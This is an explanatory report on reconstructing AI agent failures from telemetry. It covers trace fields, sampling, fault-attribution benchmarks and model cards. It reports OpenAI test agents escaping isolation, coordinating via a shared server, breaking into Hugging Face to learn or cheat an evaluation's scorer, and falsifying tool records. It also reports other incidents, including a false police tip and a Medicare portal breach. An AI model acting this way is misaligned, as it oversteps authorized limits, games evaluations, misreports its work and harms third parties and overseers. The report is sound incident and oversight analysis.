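Many current models generate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Model providers usually charge for the reasoning tokens, so they tell the customer how many there were. Since version 1.41, the conventions have had a field for that number, which is also counted in the output token total.

The shop's software can record the text of a model's reasoning only if the model provider sends it back. Some providers withhold the raw reasoning and return a summary or nothing, partly because a competitor could train its own model on the text. Turning on content capture does not recover the raw reasoning, because it never reaches the shop. If the provider returns a summary, the shop can store it with the other messages.

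In the refund run, the second model call produced 380 tokens. If the count showed that 310 of them were reasoning, an investigator would learn that the model had generated a fair amount of text before it chose A1010, but not whether that text mentioned the customer's actual order, the £100 limit or the recall. The model might have noticed the mismatch and explained it away, or it might have used 300 tokens on the wording of the refund policy.

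The model provider may still hold the raw text, and the span's response ID, a recommended field, would help the provider find it. The investigator should treat the text only as evidence of what the model wrote, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer.

### What sampling removes

Everything so far assumes that the shop kept the trace. Suppose the stale note misled the agent in 20 runs before anyone corrected it, and the shop keeps a random 1% of its traces. Each trace has a 99% chance of being dropped, so the chance that the shop drops all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance that it keeps at least one.

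The shop would have to keep about 14% of its traces to have a 95% chance of holding at least one of the 20. If it kept only 1%, the fault would have to affect 299 runs for the same chance. The regulator could learn from a single surviving trace how the fault worked, but not how many customers it had affected.

Random sampling is crude, and many companies use rules instead. Some of these rules apply at the start of a run, when little information is available. OpenTelemetry lists the fields for model calls that should be available then because they can matter for sampling: the operation, the model provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these fields depends on how the run turns out.

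Other rules apply after the run has finished, and typically keep the traces with errors or long delays. This saves money and preserves the traces that need an engineer's attention, but the runs most likely to be discarded are those in which an agent does the wrong thing without errors or long delays. The refund run had no errors and took under eight seconds, so such a rule would discard it or, at best, keep it only if it fell into a small random sample.

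The shop could fix much of this by keeping every trace that contains a call to the refund tool. The span records the tool's name even when content capture is off, so this rule needs no customer data. A narrower rule, such as keeping only traces of refunds above £100, would need the amount, which appears only in the opt-in fields.

OpenTelemetry advises software that sends messages to separate storage to do so even when it discards the span, so the messages can outlive their trace. An investigator could still read them, but the reference connecting them to the run would be lost with the span. Unless the storage system has its own index of times or conversation IDs, someone would have to search the messages by hand.

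### Size limits and deletion

Content capture records the same text repeatedly, because applications commonly resend the whole conversation to the model at each step. The field for input messages holds the chat history for that call, so the customer's first message appears on all three model spans in the refund run. If a longer run makes n model calls and each step adds k tokens to the history, the last call has about nk tokens of history, but the spans together hold about k × n(n + 1)/2. For 100 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, the spans hold about 5 million tokens for a conversation of 100,000.

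OpenTelemetry warns that captured content may exceed the limits that monitoring products place on a single field or on a batch of data. Its tracing software doesn't limit the length of a field by default, so any limit depends mainly on the product that stores the traces. Tracing software may have an option to shorten individual messages to fit. If it cut the search result after the first few hundred characters, and the note about A1010 came later, the trace would show that the search returned something but omit the part that explained the refund.

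The model provider may also have a copy of the prompts and replies, but how long it keeps them depends on its terms and the customer's contract. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days for business customers who used its models through their own software, and some customers could arrange to have their content left out of those logs. Under terms like these, the copy could be deleted before the shop's customer complained.

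## How much can be reconstructed from standard traces in controlled tests?

With content capture on, the shop's trace shows fairly clearly what caused the wrong refund. But the run is short and invented, and a reader who already knows the answer will easily find the stale note. In harder tests, researchers take runs with known faults, hide part of the record and ask a language model to work out what happened from the rest.

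These tests distinguish between detecting a failure, which means establishing that a run went wrong, and locating its cause, which means finding the step where it began to go wrong. The failure can appear many steps later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of a stale memory record at step 3 that shows up as a failure at step 18. A regulator needs detection to decide whether to investigate, and location to decide which component, and perhaps which company, to investigate. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that knowing where a failure began does not explain it or show how to correct it.

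### Faults that start early and surface late

Zhu and Pu designed *TelemetrySuffBench* to compare the two tasks on the same runs. Their software generated 312 traces of agents updating a ticket, a document or an order. Of these, 96 had no fault and 216 had one planted fault each.

In an example of a faulty run, the agent should update order A, but early on one component, such as the planner or the memory, picks up a valid label that points to order B. Several steps later, another component looks up the label, a tool updates order B, and a final check reports the mismatch. The fault originates at the step that picks up the wrong label.

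Five language models, acting as investigators, had to determine whether a fault had occurred and identify the component and step where it began. Each model received the same runs in six views, which hid different parts of the record. The detection score, F1, combines the share of faults that a model detects with the share of its fault reports that are correct.

| View | What the model could read | Detection (F1) | Origin step found |
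|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything except the answers | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Content-redacted | Steps, statuses and links, with the text blanked out | 78.9–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Metadata | Steps, statuses, links, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |
| Structural | Order, type and status of steps, and their links | 82.7–100% | 0% |
| OpenTelemetry-compatible | Fields with a direct equivalent in the conventions | 99.5–100% | At most 0.5% |

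The sixth view, based on a related set of conventions called OpenInference, kept the same fields as the OpenTelemetry view and scored in the same range.

With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the origin in 97.2% of faulty runs, GPT-5.5 in 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max in 33.8%. With the OpenTelemetry-compatible view, all five still detected nearly every failure but almost never found where it began. In 99% of cases they named the update to the wrong record as the origin, although that was only where the damage became visible. In the shop example, this would mean blaming the refund tool for paying out on the order number it received.

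### Which information the models needed

A further experiment removed one kind of information at a time from 216 of the traces, 144 of them faulty.

| Information removed | Origin step found |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3–100% |
| The choice of label | 0% |
| The registry showing what each label points to, and retrieved documents | 9.0–66.0% |
| Links between steps | 56.2–100% |
| Tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
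| What the final check observed | 39.6–99.3% |
| Final status and error text | 41.0–100% |

Four of the five models were at least as accurate without the tool data, perhaps because details of later steps had made the origin harder to identify. Accuracy was 0% when the trace contained only tool data, the final check and the status. A company could therefore keep a lot of data about what its tools did and still be unable to trace the cause from it.

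The identity of each actor also mattered. The actors' identities, the choice of label, the registry and the final check were together enough for the models to find 86.1% to 100% of origins. Without the identities, the models found 5.6% to 61.8%.

### How much of the result comes from the design

The 0.5% figure is for a conservative set of fields that Zhu and Pu chose, not for OpenTelemetry as a whole. No view represents what a company would record if it followed the conventions with content capture on. An agent's choice of label would often appear in the model's output or a tool's arguments, which are both opt-in fields, so a company that recorded them might come close to the scores for the full view.

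The zero for removing the choice of label is also due in large part to the test's design. The faulty traces come in 108 pairs. Both runs in a pair have the same task and the same wrong ending, but the planted fault, a wrong choice of label, occurs at a different component in each. Hiding that choice hides the fault almost by definition and leaves the two traces identical. Any method will then give both traces the same answer, or draw both answers from the same probabilities, so on average it can be right at most half the time.

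The models scored zero, even though that ceiling is 50%. In 98.1% of cases they named the step that looked up the label, when they could have answered that the evidence was insufficient. The design made a high score impossible, but the rest of the drop came from the models' preference for the first visible consequence.

All the main faults also belong to one generated family. The pattern held on 216 fresh traces from that family and in a small trial of a different fault, in which one component accepts evidence that it should have reconciled first. In that trial, GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of 25 origins with the full trace and none without the decision content. The trial's design set an even lower ceiling of 20% on accuracy without that content, because removing it made the faulty runs identical within groups of five.

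The detection result is the weaker of the two because, unlike the shop's refund, every faulty run ended with a check that reported a failure, and the models mostly had to notice it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failures more like the shop's, in which agents serving simulated airline and retail customers failed without raising an error. A language model that read the transcripts labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one might do better. The best single signal scored 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it came from measurements inside the agent's own model, which the tracing conventions do not cover.

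### Full and partial traces of real failures

Failures that occur naturally are a better test of whether content matters than planted ones. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 such failures from three agent systems, two working on research questions and one on software repairs. Human experts marked the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. A language model with search tools, which was also given the correct outcome of each task, then tried to find both.

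| What the model could read | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No details of the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% gain in finding the step relative to the lower score, an increase of 13 percentage points. The inputs matter because they show what information each component had when it acted. If an agent passes on a wrong order number, its output alone does not show whether it misread the number or received the wrong one.

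Even the least detailed version in this comparison contains more than a default OpenTelemetry trace, which does not include outputs. Zhu and Pu tested something closer to the default by blanking out the text in 218 of the same traces. Their five models found the decisive step in none of them, but in 9.6% to 24.3% when the text was restored. These scores may be low partly because the test cut the middle out of long requests. Still, the gap appears in failures without planted labels or matched pairs, so the importance of content does not depend on how *TelemetrySuffBench* builds its faults.

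### Why a full trace is often not enough

A method that finds the right step 30% of the time would be of little use in court. Part of the problem is that people disagree about the answer. The experts' first independent judgements scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

The answer also depends on how responsibility is assigned. Under the definition Chen and colleagues use, if a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the failure belongs to that component. In the shop, the decisive step would probably be the model's decision to refund A1010. If a manager had been responsible for checking the refund and had approved it, the decisive step would instead be the manager's approval, which the trace may not contain. A regulator might reasonably want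 to pursue both the decision and the approval.

Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures from the customer service runs and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and the step where it stopped was labeled decisive by convention. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time. Investigators should be wary of a diagnostic tool whose high accuracy comes from tests like these. The mistaken refund is the rarer kind of failure, in which a particular action did the harm.

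Long records cause a different problem. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens. The models tended to settle on a plausible cause before they had read all the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 at first, 0.479 after several requests to reconsider, and 0.608 when told to look for evidence it had not yet examined. On short records, where little remained to find, the extra rounds often led it to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

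*APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of cyberattack investigations, separately measures how much evidence the records contain and how much of it the investigator uses. Full telemetry contained enough evidence for 97.3% of the attackers' actions. Sampling reduced this to 94.7%, limits on retention to 65.3%, and keeping only network data to 37.3%. But even with full telemetry, the models' reports cited adequate evidence for only 27.5% of the actions in one comparison. The test did not use agent traces, so the percentages may not apply to them, but the results suggest that a regulator who gets a poor answer should check whether the records lacked the evidence or the investigator failed to find it.

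A full record can also contain a false entry. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted ten types of fault in five agent systems and captured inputs, outputs and timings. The best model named the right component 31% of the time. It identified nearly all the tools that returned errors. But when a guardrail, a check meant to block forbidden requests, recorded "pass" for a request it should have stopped, the model's top three guesses included that fault in only one of 25 cases. Comparing the trace with a normal run did not help, because a normal run also contains a "pass". To spot the false one, an investigator has to know the policy and apply it to the request. A field for the manager's approval would have the same weakness if anything other than the manager's decision could fill it in.

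### When two histories leave the same record

The matched pairs are an example of non-identifiability, which means that two or more different histories would leave exactly the same record. No person or model, however capable, can tell from the record alone which history happened, so the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient.

Zhu and Pu tested whether models give that answer. They gave the models pairs of identical traces with different origins and told them to abstain if the evidence did not support a single origin. When the traces contained little information, no model named an unsupported origin. When the traces contained a lot of information, but still not enough to tell the two origins apart, the results varied widely. The table shows how often each model named a single origin anyway, first with the plain instruction and then with an instruction to rule out the alternatives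 before answering.

| Model | Plain instruction | Rule out alternatives first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instruction also led GPT-5.6 Sol to decline more of the cases that did have an answer, 34% compared with 24.3% before. For a regulator, unsupported answers are probably more dangerous than these refusals, because they name a component and come with a detailed trace that appears to support them.

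An agent's reasons can also be impossible to recover from a trace. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe two runs in which an agent makes the same database check, once because it is working through a list and once because it is reacting to a word in an error message. The tool calls are identical, and any reason given in the model's output may be a rationalisation.

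Mishra and Sharad prove that telemetry with no record of delegation cannot show which permission an agent used. Sharma and Shah cite this proof to explain why their proposed architecture passes a delegation identifier along with each action. Suppose the shop's delivery manager and product manager each give the agent one permission to spend up to £150 a day on refunds, the delivery manager for late orders and the product manager for recalled kettles. Two customers want refunds for recalled kettles that also arrived late, one for £80 and one for £90. The agent pays both. Either permission could cover either refund, so there are four possible histories.

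| Permission used for £80 | Permission used for £90 | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Late orders | Late orders | Delivery manager's, by £20 |
| Late orders | Recall | None |
| Recall | Late orders | None |
| Recall | Recall | Product manager's, by £20 |

All four histories can leave the same two successful refund calls, so the regulator cannot tell whether the agent overspent or, if it did, whose limit it broke. Nothing shows that the four histories are equally likely, so counting the rows does not establish a 50% chance of a breach. Ten such refunds would have 2^10, or 1,024, possible histories.

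Investigators group actions by trace, session or time and hope that the groups match the permissions. Mishra and Sharad tested this on simulated workflows in which they knew the true delegations. Grouping by trace recovered a median of 6% of the actions under a delegation when an agent used several tools in parallel, and 4% when it retried often. In a third workflow, grouping by trace recovered all of the actions, but only because each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace. Grouping by time recovered a median of 100%, but it can also include actions under other delegations that used the same tools at about the same time. In the shop, it would put both kettle refunds in one group, with no way to divide them between the two managers.

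## What could investigators establish about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to use a shared server as an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to join the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for ways to cheat.

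Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked out those numbers in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using records that OpenAI showed them on its premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Hugging Face and OpenAI also published reconstructions, each based on partly different records. Nobody knew the right answer in advance, as researchers do when they plant faults in test traces.

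### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company used the log to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used.

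Hugging Face first tried to read the log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face compiled it by matching its own logs with some of the agents' logs, which it retrieved while stopping the attack. The agents' logs came from an outside sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, which the agents had used as their base. The timeline starts two days before the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers, so the server logs could not have shown how the attack began.

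According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira noticed that, in the recovered actions, every destructive command to the company's cloud services included a setting that only simulates the action. Carreira concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A default agent trace would omit tool arguments such as this setting, so it would look much the same whether an agent had deleted a server or only simulated deleting it.

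### What the outside investigators received

METR and Redwood agreed the terms of their investigation with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Main progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | A partial draft, with little confidence that the data were complete |
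| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Approximate times for actions; evidence that most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Nearly every message traced to the agent that wrote it |

Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its raw reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens. Most of the 1.2 million board entries were fragments of files. The investigators identified about 63,000 separate messages and about 6,000 files, of which they could decode about 4,500. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

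Wijk and colleagues could check the transcripts against the message board because both recorded the same events. On the second visit, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the writer's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion.

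For the third visit, OpenAI instead searched for every run that had accessed the board. The investigators checked another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to the responsible agent. They concluded that the new set covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A regulator who received only transcripts could not have run this test, and might have assumed the first 285 were complete.

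The smaller set had also misled them. Many messages mentioned "PHASEONE", which the investigators took to be a stage of some large project. With the fuller set, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

### What was missing or doubtful

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw the time at t₀ and again n steps later at t₁, they dated step k to t₀ + (k/n)(t₁ − t₀). For example, if an agent saw 14:00 and then 14:10 twenty steps later, the fifth step would be dated 14:02:30.

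The method was tested by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. The test provides little evidence about the method's accuracy in stretches where agents rarely saw a clock. Every span in a standard trace has a start and end time, so even default telemetry would have been better evidence of timing than the transcripts.

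Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. When the environment an agent ran in was reset, the latest part of its transcript disappeared, along with the agent's memory of that activity. One agent found its own messages on the board and did not remember sending them. Some transcripts also ended early.

The copy of the message board had weaknesses too. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, so the agents could have altered the board before the copy was made. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely but could not rule it out. They also saw no messages from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company preserved the old server's storage.

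About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that the agents had falsified. According to their written reasoning, the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This seems inconsistent with the altered records in the transcripts it handed over, unless the graders and monitors use a different log. The two reports do not resolve this.

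The investigators could not query the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that outsiders could only read what the model had done, not test whether it would do the same or something worse in future.

OpenAI also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training in May and most of the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation.

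The agreement let OpenAI redact any non-public information from the published report. The private version included more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions.

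Three people could not read this much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and its first search for deception missed the falsified tool records. Its summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they described. For example, when an agent hid a malicious code change behind a harmless description, the summary did not make the deception clear. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

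### Which record supported which finding

The last column estimates what investigators could have learned if the agents had left only what OpenTelemetry's conventions record by default, mainly the names of models and tools, times, token counts and errors.

| Finding | Main evidence | From default telemetry alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part | Transcripts | Only if someone already knew which runs to look at |
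| When each agent acted | Clock readings in the transcripts | Yes, and more precisely |
| The agents were communicating | Message board and transcripts | No |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | AI search of the transcripts | No |
| Which agents assigned work to others | Messages matched to their writers and readers | No |
| Why the agents joined | Raw reasoning | No |
| What they did inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs, the agents' recovered logs and OpenAI's records | No |

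Default telemetry would reveal less about this attack than about the shop's refund, where the trace at least includes the name of a refund tool. OpenAI's agents had general tools, such as a command line, that can run almost anything. The tool's name would be the same whether an agent was compiling a program, posting to the board or attacking Hugging Face. A reader might notice unusually long runs with many tool calls, but persistent work on a hard task looks like that too.

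A standard trace also links the steps of a single run. These runs were supposed to be independent, so no parent span would connect one agent's message to another agent's action. The investigators had to match the text of messages to make that connection. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to the coordinator named PHASEONE, which had no authority to delegate it.

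Any agent could post on the board under any name, so a name did not prove who had written a message. One agent accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then began publishing keys for signing their messages, although one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. The investigators relied on the transcripts to confirm who had written the messages.

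The reasoning mattered most for establishing motive. Hugging Face inferred that the attack was an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes it similarly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By its classification, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other runs. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for around 60% and the solutions or records for roughly 30%.

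Those percentages are rough, because the investigators did not check the classifications carefully and the two motives often overlapped. Still, a log of downloads could not have separated the motives, since an agent might download a private dataset for either reason. The reasoning also contains direct evidence that agents recognised the limits of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

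OpenAI could supply this reasoning because it ran its own models. If a company only buys access to a model, investigators may have to infer its agents' motives from their actions, as Hugging Face did.

### What only OpenAI could examine

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists questions METR wants answered, including how an agent's reasoning developed, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The table compares the access METR asked for with what the Hugging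 Face investigators got.

| Access METR asked for | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or environments to recreate the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | None |

Only OpenAI could therefore look for the cause in training. It reports that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the internal model's training runs, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to the company, but Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their work.

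The public also depends on OpenAI to learn what it knew before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's report that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run using the shared server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The server failed on 4 July, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

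At that point, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Some staff had already seen the evidence, so more telemetry alone would not have solved this problem. Automated monitoring might have helped, but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research tests like this one. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though that kind of claim is easier to make once a company knows what to look for.

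Even after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had carried it out. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a separate alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and it found stolen Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. OpenAI reported the credentials the next day, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they connected it by matching credentials and account names, not through a shared trace identifier.

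### Two incidents that took months to come to light

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. By contrast, the Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal for Medicare data in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Such a delay can come from late detection, late notification or both. A legal reporting deadline can speed up notification, but it does little about an incident the company has not yet noticed.

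In a smaller case in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam, so the police had little reason to investigate its source. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because the intrusion showed up in its own systems, but discovering the false tip depended on Anthropic checking its records of what the model had done.

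## How did model cards become official evidence, and what do they leave out?

A trace exists only after an agent has run, and the company that ran it usually keeps the trace private. Before an incident, a regulator mostly has to rely on what the developer has published about the model inside the agent. This is usually a model card, which describes the model's uses, tests and limits. Researchers proposed model cards as a voluntary practice, but California now accepts them as a way to meet a legal duty, and a European code of practice includes an official form with several of the same headings.

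### Why the first cards reported results by group

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model they release. The paper, presented at a conference in January 2019, responded to failures discovered only after companies had deployed their models. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Any documents supplied with these models gave buyers little warning.

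An overall error rate can hide this kind of failure. Suppose the model behind the employer's hiring agent wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 qualified applicants, a rate of 5%. If 900 of the applicants are under age 50 and the model wrongly rejects 27 of them, the error rate for that group is 3%. The model also wrongly rejects 23 of the 100 older applicants, a rate of 23%.

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, such as age and sex together. They cite a failed lawsuit from 1976. The judges reasoned that General Motors could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people, but the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs. In the paper's sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, a "smiling" label was much more likely to be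 wrong for older men than for other groups.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists policymakers among the readers of model cards, along with people harmed by a model, who might use a card to seek a remedy. It also says that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. Mitchell and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and suggested outside audits as a complement.

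### From two pages to two hundred

A model rarely reaches the public by itself. The company that releases it may add filters, tools and other models, and a system card covers the whole combination. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US government agency NTIA, distinguishes system cards from model cards in this way, although companies often use the names loosely.

Model cards have also become much longer. Workroom Productions (2026), a software testing consultancy, counted six pages of tests in Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 and more than 200 in its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The later card covers subjects such as honesty and evasion, and includes a psychologist's analysis of the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares them.

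A regulator can learn far more from a 200-page card than from a two-page one, but the developer still chooses which tests to run and describe. tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that a system card can disclose the basis for releasing a system without proving that the decision was correct.

### What the official versions kept and dropped

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's documentation duties. Companies that sign its transparency chapter must record all the information listed in the chapter's Model Documentation Form, though they can use another layout. They must also keep old versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market.

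The public has no right to see the completed form, although the code encourages companies to consider publishing some of it. Each field is marked for the Commission's AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own systems). The authorities receive their fields only on request, and they can request only what is strictly necessary for the task at hand. Downstream providers receive theirs without having to ask, and can request further information about the model's capabilities and limitations. If the shop built its refund agent itself, it would probably count as a downstream provider.

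California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to publish a "transparency report" when they release a new one or substantially modify an existing one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that this duty applies to all frontier developers, not only those with revenue above $500 million. Developers above that threshold must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer can meet either duty by putting the information in a model card or system card.

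The table compares the nine headings from the original proposal with the two official lists.

| Original heading | EU form | California report |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Expanded, with size, architecture and licence | Release date, languages, types of output, a way to contact the developer |
| Intended use | Kept, with the acceptable use policy | Kept, with restrictions on use |
| Factors that affect performance, such as age or lighting | Dropped | Dropped |
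| Metrics | Dropped | Dropped |
| Evaluation data | Kept | Dropped |
| Training data | Expanded | Dropped |
| Results, including by group | Dropped | Catastrophic-risk results only, from large developers |
| Ethical considerations | Checks for unsuitable or biased training data | Catastrophic risks only, from large developers |
| Caveats and recommendations | No general field | No general field |
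| Added since the proposal | Energy use, computing power, distribution channels, evidence that the model is authentic | Role of outside evaluators, other steps taken under the developer's safety framework |

Neither list includes results by group, which were the main point of the original proposal. The omission is understandable, because a general-purpose model might screen job applicants, write software or answer customers, and the relevant groups differ each time. The developer of a smile detector, which has only one use, can work out which groups matter. The AI Act partly compensates by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to cover, where appropriate, how well it performs for the people it is meant to be used on. The employer might therefore get figures on older applicants from the company that built the hiring system, but would not find them on the official form for the underlying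 model.

The EU form has no field for test results. The code's separate chapter on safety and security covers evaluations of the most advanced models. For any other model, an authority could review the whole form and still not know how often the model makes mistakes.

The intended reader has changed too. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) mentions a concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. The official versions seem to have moved further in that direction. An applicant the hiring agent rejected could not demand the EU form, and would find little in a California report relevant to the rejection.

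### How completely developers fill in the headings

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of voluntary model cards, examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
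|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
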